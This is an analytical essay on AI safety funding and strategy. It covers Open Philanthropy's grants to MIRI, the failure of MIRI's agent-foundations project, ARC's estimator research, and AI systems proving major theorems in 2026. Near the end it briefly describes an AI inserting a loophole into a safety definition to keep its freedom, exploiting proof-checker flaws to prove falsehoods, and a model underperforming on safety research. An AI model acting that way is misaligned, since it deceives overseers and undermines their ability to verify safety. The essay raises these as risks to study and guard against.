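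One problem was that existing theories treated an agent as separate from its environment, whereas a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. Another was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if the proof would take a century to find. A sensible reasoner would assign a 10% probability to some distant digit of pi being a 7 until it had computed the digit.

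MIRI's best-known answer to the second problem is logical induction, from 2016. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where computer programs bet on mathematical statements. It sets the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The procedure is much too slow to use. ARC's estimators are also meant to predict the result of a computation without carrying it out in full, but they have to use little enough compute to compete with sampling.

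### A grant despite the reviews

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so it organised a review of five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

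Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". In Open Philanthropy's summary, a bright graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years without supervision. The advisers doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

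Open Philanthropy therefore gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, dates the award to August 2016 in its record *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy thought its reviewers might be wrong, because hardly anyone was qualified to assess the work, and that few traditional funders would support MIRI if the reviewers were wrong. It also hoped to bring more people with unusual views into a very small field, and wanted to reward MIRI for publicising the alignment problem early. It admitted that one could argue for any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year.

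MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, but Open Philanthropy also had no good way to tell whether the research was working.

Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough reassessment after two years. It said in advance that renewing its support would probably require a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. The first two conditions were reasonable, though neither had a threshold. The third was so broad that MIRI was almost certain to meet it.

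### From $500,000 to $14.6 million

Open Philanthropy renewed the grant after 14 months, giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 to cover about half of its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

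How much one good review should count depends on how many other people the funder asked. Suppose a strong researcher would be enthusiastic about valuable work 30% of the time and about worthless work 5% of the time. A single enthusiastic review would raise a 2% chance that the work is valuable to 11%. If the funder had asked five such people and only one was enthusiastic, the chance would rise to 3.5%. Open Philanthropy had previously looked for a comparably qualified enthusiast without finding one, so the smaller increase may be closer to the truth.

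The word "nontrivial" also doesn't specify the chance of success, which the decision depended on. If, as before, $10 million spent elsewhere would reduce takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points, the $3.75 million grant had to reduce it by about 0.04 points to do as well. The break-even chance of success was then 0.75%, assuming that success would remove 10 points of risk, that nobody else would have done the work, and that the grant deserved half the credit. Someone could reasonably call both 0.5% and 5% nontrivial, but only 5% would have justified the grant.

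Two more grants followed.

| Date | Amount | Period | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | The reviewers might be wrong; MIRI's earlier contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's combined judgements |
| April 2020 (announced) | $7,703,750 | Two years | A committee's combined judgements |

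In its short explanations of the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy says it saw the pros and cons much as before and let the committee set the amount. Neither explanation mentions the reassessment planned in 2016 or whether MIRI had met the conditions. The four grants totalled $14.6 million, more than half of it in the last one. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for the next two years.

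### A failure without a diagnosis

The good review covered logical induction, but MIRI was already moving its main effort elsewhere. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes a search for new foundations for AI that would replace gradient descent and make a system's thinking transparent from the start. MIRI kept most of the results private, partly because it feared they could help others build more powerful AI. Soares acknowledged that this would make it harder for donors to know whether the work deserved support. Even insiders had to judge progress mostly by abstract arguments rather than concrete demonstrations.

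In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". It remained MIRI's main project for about two more years. On 21 December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They thought progress was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive, and that researchers in that position should switch to something with a real chance of being ready in time.

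Soares didn't know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. It would make sense for another team to try again if the first had made mistakes, but not if the theory was wrong. A failed long shot can warn others away from a dead end, but because MIRI had kept the details private, outsiders couldn't investigate for themselves and got only a vague warning.

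Finding more promising plans also took time. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for them, while supporting its older research on a smaller scale and writing up its views. MIRI (2024) reports expenses of at least $5.4 million a year in that period, so the two years cost at least $10.8 million. A funder that expects to save money by stopping a project early should allow for spending during a search like this.

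In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Bourgon, its chief executive, explained in January 2024 that it considered alignment research "very unlikely" to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had made this seem more achievable. Bourgon also thought such policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but MIRI believed they had better odds than research. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term.

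MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) planned to continue the research independently and asked readers to fund it. MIRI has had no trouble raising money for its new strategy. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

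### What one failure can show

A long-shot funder should expect most of its projects to fail, so MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether the approach is sound. Suppose someone thinks theory projects of this kind are equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of success. A failure has a 90% probability under the optimistic view and 99% under the pessimistic one, so one failure lowers the probability of the optimistic view only from 50% to 48%. The pessimistic view would become ten times as likely as the optimistic one after about 24 independent failures in a row.

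MIRI's experience is also only weak evidence that nobody can solve alignment. A commenter on Bourgon's post estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If those assumptions were wrong, their attempts could all fail for the same reason. But MIRI had changed course mainly because it expected to run out of time, and it could be right about that even if the problem is solvable.

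The advisers' warning about deep learning is a better basis for judging the grants, because Open Philanthropy had it from the start. Suppose MIRI had a 0.2% chance of success if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, and a 4% chance otherwise. If the two cases were equally likely, its overall chance was 2.1%, well above the 0.75% that the 2017 grant needed. Once the deep-learning case became 90% likely, its overall chance fell below 0.6%. A funder could have tracked this change by watching what neural networks could do, without seeing MIRI's private results.

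Soares lists the research's by-products as logical induction, new theories of decision-making and early descriptions of problems such as corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction. He says machine-learning researchers don't use the theories and were never supposed to, because the theories were meant to make people less confused. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee calls Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency in AI. That may be true, but it is an insider's judgement, and much more work would be needed to get from clearer discussion to a safer model.

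The people who learned from MIRI may matter more than its theorems. In 2020 MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger mentored Mark Xu, who later joined ARC and wrote its main account of how to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had hoped its funding would increase the supply of researchers in this way. But other safety groups could also have trained people, and there were more such groups by 2020 than in 2016.

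MIRI's leaders deserve credit for declaring the failure themselves. Researchers have strong reasons to keep going, and a funder that had just committed $7.7 million was unlikely to make them stop. Already having the money probably made it easier to be honest, as did receiving it as general support, which MIRI could keep if it changed its plans. But MIRI had published no test that the project had to pass. It had already found the concrete results disappointing in December 2019, and a test might have led it to stop then.

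The same employee says that people at MIRI seem to be "pretty calibrated" about their projects' chances of working out. A list of forecasts and results would help show how far to trust researchers' stated probabilities, but the comment doesn't include one. According to the 2016 review, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, which Open Philanthropy thought might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. The programme's outcome is only a slight reason to discount his 10% estimate for ARC, since he could have been more optimistic than the other advisers and still expected MIRI to fail.

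### How ARC's bet differs

ARC's progress is much easier to check than MIRI's was, because ARC measures its estimates against sampling, whereas MIRI expected even good work to leave reviewers unimpressed. ARC also publishes its methods, so outsiders can improve them, as contestants did within months in 2026. Demski thinks secrecy slowed MIRI's research by cutting it off from this kind of feedback. But ARC's comparison with sampling could mislead if it covers only random networks, which are the easier part of ARC's problem.

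ARC is also studying the technology that developers use. MIRI's later project would have helped only if developers had adopted a new kind of AI, or at least learned to build one in time. ARC's method would work alongside ordinary training, so the strongest objection from Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016 doesn't apply to ARC. ARC still has to extend its method from networks with a few hundred parameters to models with trillions, but that is more direct than starting from an ideal agent.

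ARC is clearly worse off than MIRI only in how much time it has. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda in 2014, they had to explain why anyone should start work on a problem that was probably decades away. MIRI took six years to declare its main project a failure and three more to announce its new strategy. Christiano now thinks superintelligence could be only a year away. MIRI's reason for giving up in 2020 could therefore apply to ARC even if ARC's theory is correct, and ARC would have to notice sooner than MIRI did.

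## Whether to leave the work to AI mathematicians

ARC has less time than MIRI had, but it can get help from AI systems that MIRI never had. In the autumn of 2026, such systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and ARC's bet is largely mathematical. ARC's researchers could use these systems to work much faster, or take other jobs and leave the problem to AI.

### Proofs that nobody had read

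On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) ranked the day among the biggest in the history of mathematics. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. This almost certainly means no fast algorithm can do it.

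Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She could not read OpenAI's paper without help from AI, and called its central construction "alien craziness". But OpenAI also supplied a version that the proof-checking program Lean could verify, so mathematicians could rely on the result before any of them understood it.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any point is very close to what a simple random model predicts. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects people will need years to work out its ideas for themselves.

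The Riemann hypothesis also appears in an example from Mike Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Winer estimates what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. He presumes that about half do, and that checking one number reveals nothing about the others. When he wrote, nobody had proved the second presumption, though he noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC's kind of reasoning can therefore give a good estimate long before anyone has a proof. Conversely, an AI system that excels at proving theorems may be bad at explaining a trained network.

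One of OpenAI's October results has a gap much like the one in ARC's plan. It shows that every operation on a quantum computer has a helper function that makes the operation fast to carry out, but it gives no efficient way to construct the helper. ARC's matching sampling principle similarly holds only that a suitable explanation exists. Proving the principle would be a great achievement, but ARC would still have to find the explanations.

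### Research tasks that agents finish alone

Most research is less tidy than proving a theorem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' abilities were uneven, with a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

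Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development and that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

These success rates are too low for an agent to carry out a long project alone, unless something can catch its mistakes. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, and an agent has a 35% chance of completing each. If it gets one attempt at each task, its chance of completing all ten is about 1 in 36,000. With a perfect checker and up to ten independent attempts at each task, that chance rises to 87%.

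A proof checker comes close to this ideal, which helps explain how the same technology can settle the Riemann hypothesis yet fail at half of an afternoon's ordinary research tasks. Whether AI can solve ARC's problems may therefore depend less on how hard they are for people than on whether a computer can recognise a correct answer.

### A counterexample to ARC's conjecture

AI has already settled one of ARC's own questions, whether a stronger version of the matching sampling principle holds. In this version, a mechanistic estimator must beat sampling, not only match it. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report the result in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, a note published on 4 December.

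After n random runs, sampling has an expected squared error proportional to 1/n. Adding up these errors as n increases gives a multiple of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which the total stays finite. This requires the error to shrink slightly faster than sampling's, giving a speedup that grows with the logarithm of the computing budget. The natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, so this is a modest advantage.

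Hilton and colleagues found estimators that achieve it for several problems, including estimating the fraction of possible answers that satisfy a random logic formula. But during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model disproved the general conjecture by finding a case where no estimator can achieve it.

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which never required the extra speedup, or ARC's hope of much larger gains on trained networks. But Christiano had written in the summer that ARC believed mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method for all problems. The counterexample refutes one precise form of that belief, which is a reason to be a little more sceptical of ARC's other general conjectures.

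It is also useful for ARC to learn this early. In the earlier example, a team that stopped if it failed a test after one year spent 2.04 years on average. If AI help brought the test forward to six months, and the team still needed four more years after passing, the average would fall to

0.5 + 0.26 × 4 = 1.54 years.

Trying the plan would then cost a quarter less, even if AI did nothing to raise its chance of success.

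### What ARC can hand over

Winer calls the search for estimators "extremely parallelizable". He imagines one academic extending ARC's results to transformers, the networks behind language models, while another works on Turing machines and a third on a problem from condensed matter physics. A group of AI agents could now take the place of each academic.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes the cost of one such project. Resolution, an AI safety startup, wanted a computer-checked version of a deep theorem in geometry that it hopes will help explain how neural networks generalise. One of its researchers worked with agents to write a 112-page plan, and an AI system then directed other agents to carry it out. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. That is less than the lowest salary in ARC's advertised range, and the earlier rough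 estimate of ARC's yearly costs, $2.5 million, would pay for about 18 such projects. But Resolution's agents were following existing literature, and much of what ARC needs is not in the literature.

Some parts of ARC's agenda are much readier for this treatment than others.

| Part of the agenda | How well defined it is |
|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks | Exact limits on error and computing time, but no definition of "mechanistic" |
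| A network with one trained layer | As above, and ARC has solved part of the problem |
| Real-world data | Bounded technical questions that require a lot of background |
| Structure in fully trained networks | Examples and guesses, but no general definition |
| A target to align to | Several proposals, but no mathematical definition |
| Anomaly detection | No mathematical conjecture |

Even the first row has a serious gap. Neyman called the matching sampling principle a "semi-formalization" when he introduced it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Ordinary sampling already meets the principle's limits on explanation length, running time and error, so an AI system given only those limits could submit sampling as a technically correct answer. What the principle requires beyond sampling depends on one word that ARC cannot define.

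The stronger conjecture didn't have this problem, because sampling fails its numerical test. That probably made it easier for an AI system to settle.

The work in the third row is harder to delegate than it looks. Winer says ARC would need to do some work before it could give outsiders manageable pieces of the problem. AI agents can absorb background much faster than academics, but somebody still has to write it down.

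The lack of a definition matters most in the fourth row, structure in trained networks. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without any training data. A short program containing the rules and the learning method, plus a random seed, describes the finished network completely. But an estimator could use that description only by repeating the whole training run. Winer suspects that a useful explanation would include a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC can't ask anyone to prove that this works until it specifies exactly what the programs should achieve.

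AI could still help people find the right definitions. It might find a counterexample in a day that would take a colleague a month, so researchers would waste much less time on bad definitions. But someone must still recognise when a definition that survives every attempt to refute it has nothing to do with safety. This judgement is hardest to make about the target. Winer says few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to think productively about the target, and that ARC won't be able to test its ideas about it for years.

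### Only the difference counts

AI help makes ARC's problem more likely to be solvable in time, but also more likely to be solved without ARC. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's result was slightly stronger, but without it a proof would still have appeared only hours later.

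People working on such problems now have to consider whether AI will solve them first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result because of rumours that AI had a proof.

ARC's questions are less exposed to this kind of race because they are not famous. Companies have a reason to try their models on the Riemann hypothesis, but few people would think to ask about the cumulative squared error of a mechanistic estimator. The OpenAI model found its counterexample because ARC had posed the question. For now, ARC probably contributes more counterfactually by choosing and defining problems than by solving them.

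Suppose success requires somebody to define the problem correctly and somebody to solve it. Suppose also that ARC raises the chance of a good definition in time from 20% to 30%, and that a well-defined problem has a 40% chance of being solved. ARC then raises the overall chance of success from 8% to 12%, and only that increase of 4 percentage points counts in its favour.

AI help can change each of these numbers:

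| Case | Good definition, without / with ARC | Solution, given a definition | Success, without / with ARC | ARC adds | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 20% / 30% | 40% | 8% / 12% | 4 points | 0.33 |
| AI helps solve the problem | 20% / 30% | 80% | 16% / 24% | 8 points | 0.33 |
| AI also helps define it | 60% / 65% | 80% | 48% / 52% | 4 points | 0.08 |
| AI hardly needs ARC to define it | 90% / 91% | 80% | 72% / 72.8% | 0.8 points | 0.01 |

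If AI only makes solutions easier to find, ARC's work becomes twice as valuable, since a good definition is more likely to lead to one. In the third case, the counterfactual share falls by about three-quarters, but ARC still adds 4 points because success is much more likely overall. A falling share is therefore not enough reason to leave the work to AI. The decision depends on the difference between the chance of success with and without ARC's work.

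In the last case there is hardly any difference. If success removes 10 percentage points of takeover risk, ARC's work reduces the risk by only 0.08 points, and a team whose other work would reduce it by 0.1 points should do the other work. AI could also make ARC's work less valuable by improving existing safety methods, because a backup is worth less when people are less likely to need it.

The results from autumn 2026 are evidence for something close to the second case. AI systems solved problems that people had already stated precisely. The results give much less evidence about whether AI can turn a vague worry about deceptive models into the right mathematical question, so they are a better argument for working at ARC than for leaving it. This could change quickly, and anyone relying on the second case should check whether it still holds with each new generation of models.

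### Christiano's case against waiting

Christiano's case for starting now predates OpenAI's October release. He thinks it would be hard to begin an ambitious project later unless someone had already broken it down into clear tasks, because he expects emergencies to take up people's attention and AI's conceptual work to be unreliable. Even very capable AI systems would have trouble doing years of research in a few months, because some steps have to wait for others. And people might not understand an unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it.

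The autumn's proofs show that AI systems can do original mathematics of the highest quality, at least when there is a precise question, which weakens one part of this argument. They also strengthen Christiano's point about understanding. If mathematicians need years to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a government with six months to decide whether an AI system is safe cannot expect its advisers to master a new theory of neural networks in that time.

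People may not need to understand the whole solution, though. ARC never expected its explanations to be readable, and a developer could use a computer-checked guarantee without following its proof, but somebody would still have to understand what it guaranteed. A proof that a model almost never triggers a catastrophe detector would be worthless if the detector missed the catastrophes that mattered. Working out in advance what to prove could therefore save a great deal of time in a crisis, even if AI later supplied the entire proof.

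Faster research also doesn't help much if the danger arrives sooner by the same factor. In the November interview, as Mowshowitz quotes him, Christiano's main short-term worry was that AI development is becoming more automated. Suppose ARC needs six years of work and has three. If AI makes both ARC and AI developers three times as fast, ARC needs two years and has one, and is no more likely to finish. ARC gains only if AI speeds up ARC's research more than it speeds up the development of dangerous systems. That may be true in mathematics, because it needs few experiments and computers can check the results.

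### Letting AI find the solution

In his summary of the same interview, Patel describes a more optimistic hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI improves rapidly by doing its own research. People who are confident of this could reasonably work on security or on slowing development, and leave alignment theory to AI systems.

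The best evidence for this hope comes from problems with clear scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each one tried to reduce a single kind of misbehaviour in another model, such as deception or flattery. It read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it and tried to improve its scores on public safety benchmarks. Across ten kinds of misbehaviour, the best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

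The improvements also carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the automated researchers had not trained for, so the automated researchers were not simply exploiting quirks in the tests. But eight hours is a short time for a person to do research, and all ten problems came with a way to measure success. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with ones that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, which Christiano helped to pose in 2021. They cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on such problems because people might not notice their mistakes.

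Most of ARC's undefined problems are of this kind. An AI system that wanted to keep its freedom could propose a plausible definition of safety that contained a loophole, and a proof checker would verify every theorem built on it. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI system could also almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws in Lean, a proof checker, to prove something false, though he sees no sign that any has done so.

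*AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, underperforms on safety research tasks, which is some reason for caution about how well AI systems do safety work. If a model is worse at safety research than at making AI more powerful, an intelligence explosion could produce dangerous AI before anyone solves the safety problems.

It is still not unreasonable to hope that AI will solve the problem, because systems too weak to take over might be good enough to do the research, and people could compare proposals from several of them. But someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of finding the solution alone must still plan for the futures in which it doesn't. ARC's work could matter in some of those futures, and it could also help AI succeed by giving it better questions. Leaving everything to AI makes sense only if people would contribute less by preparing than by doing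 other work.

### Which work to do first

ARC has chosen to continue its research and to automate it. In the summer, when its researchers were already relying heavily on AI, it advertised for an automation lead, an engineer who would build better tools, make its use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. Its collaboration with OpenAI has since given it access to a model that isn't available to the public. This is a large advantage for a small nonprofit, but it leaves part of ARC's research dependent on a company whose safety Christiano helps oversee as a board member.

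AI that can do mathematics also changes the order in which researchers should tackle problems. Suppose a problem would take a researcher six months today, but a year from now AI could solve it with one month of supervision. Waiting saves five months of the researcher's time but delays the answer from month 6 to month 13. If nothing else depends on the answer, the researcher should wait and work on something that AI is bad at. But Christiano believes there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year, and if it arrives, the answer could come too late. A problem that holds up the rest of the plan, such as explaining a network with one trained layer, is worth starting now.

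Winer says that solving concrete technical problems has made ARC's larger plan clearer, and that ARC still learns something important each time it builds an estimator for a new kind of network. This is a reason for ARC's researchers not to give all the calculations to AI and concentrate on definitions. People who receive a finished solution may not learn the same lesson, especially if it reads like OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If AI agents produce ten solutions a month and each takes a researcher a month to understand, a team of five can understand only half of them. ARC would then gain more from AI systems that explain their solutions well than from systems that produce twice as many.
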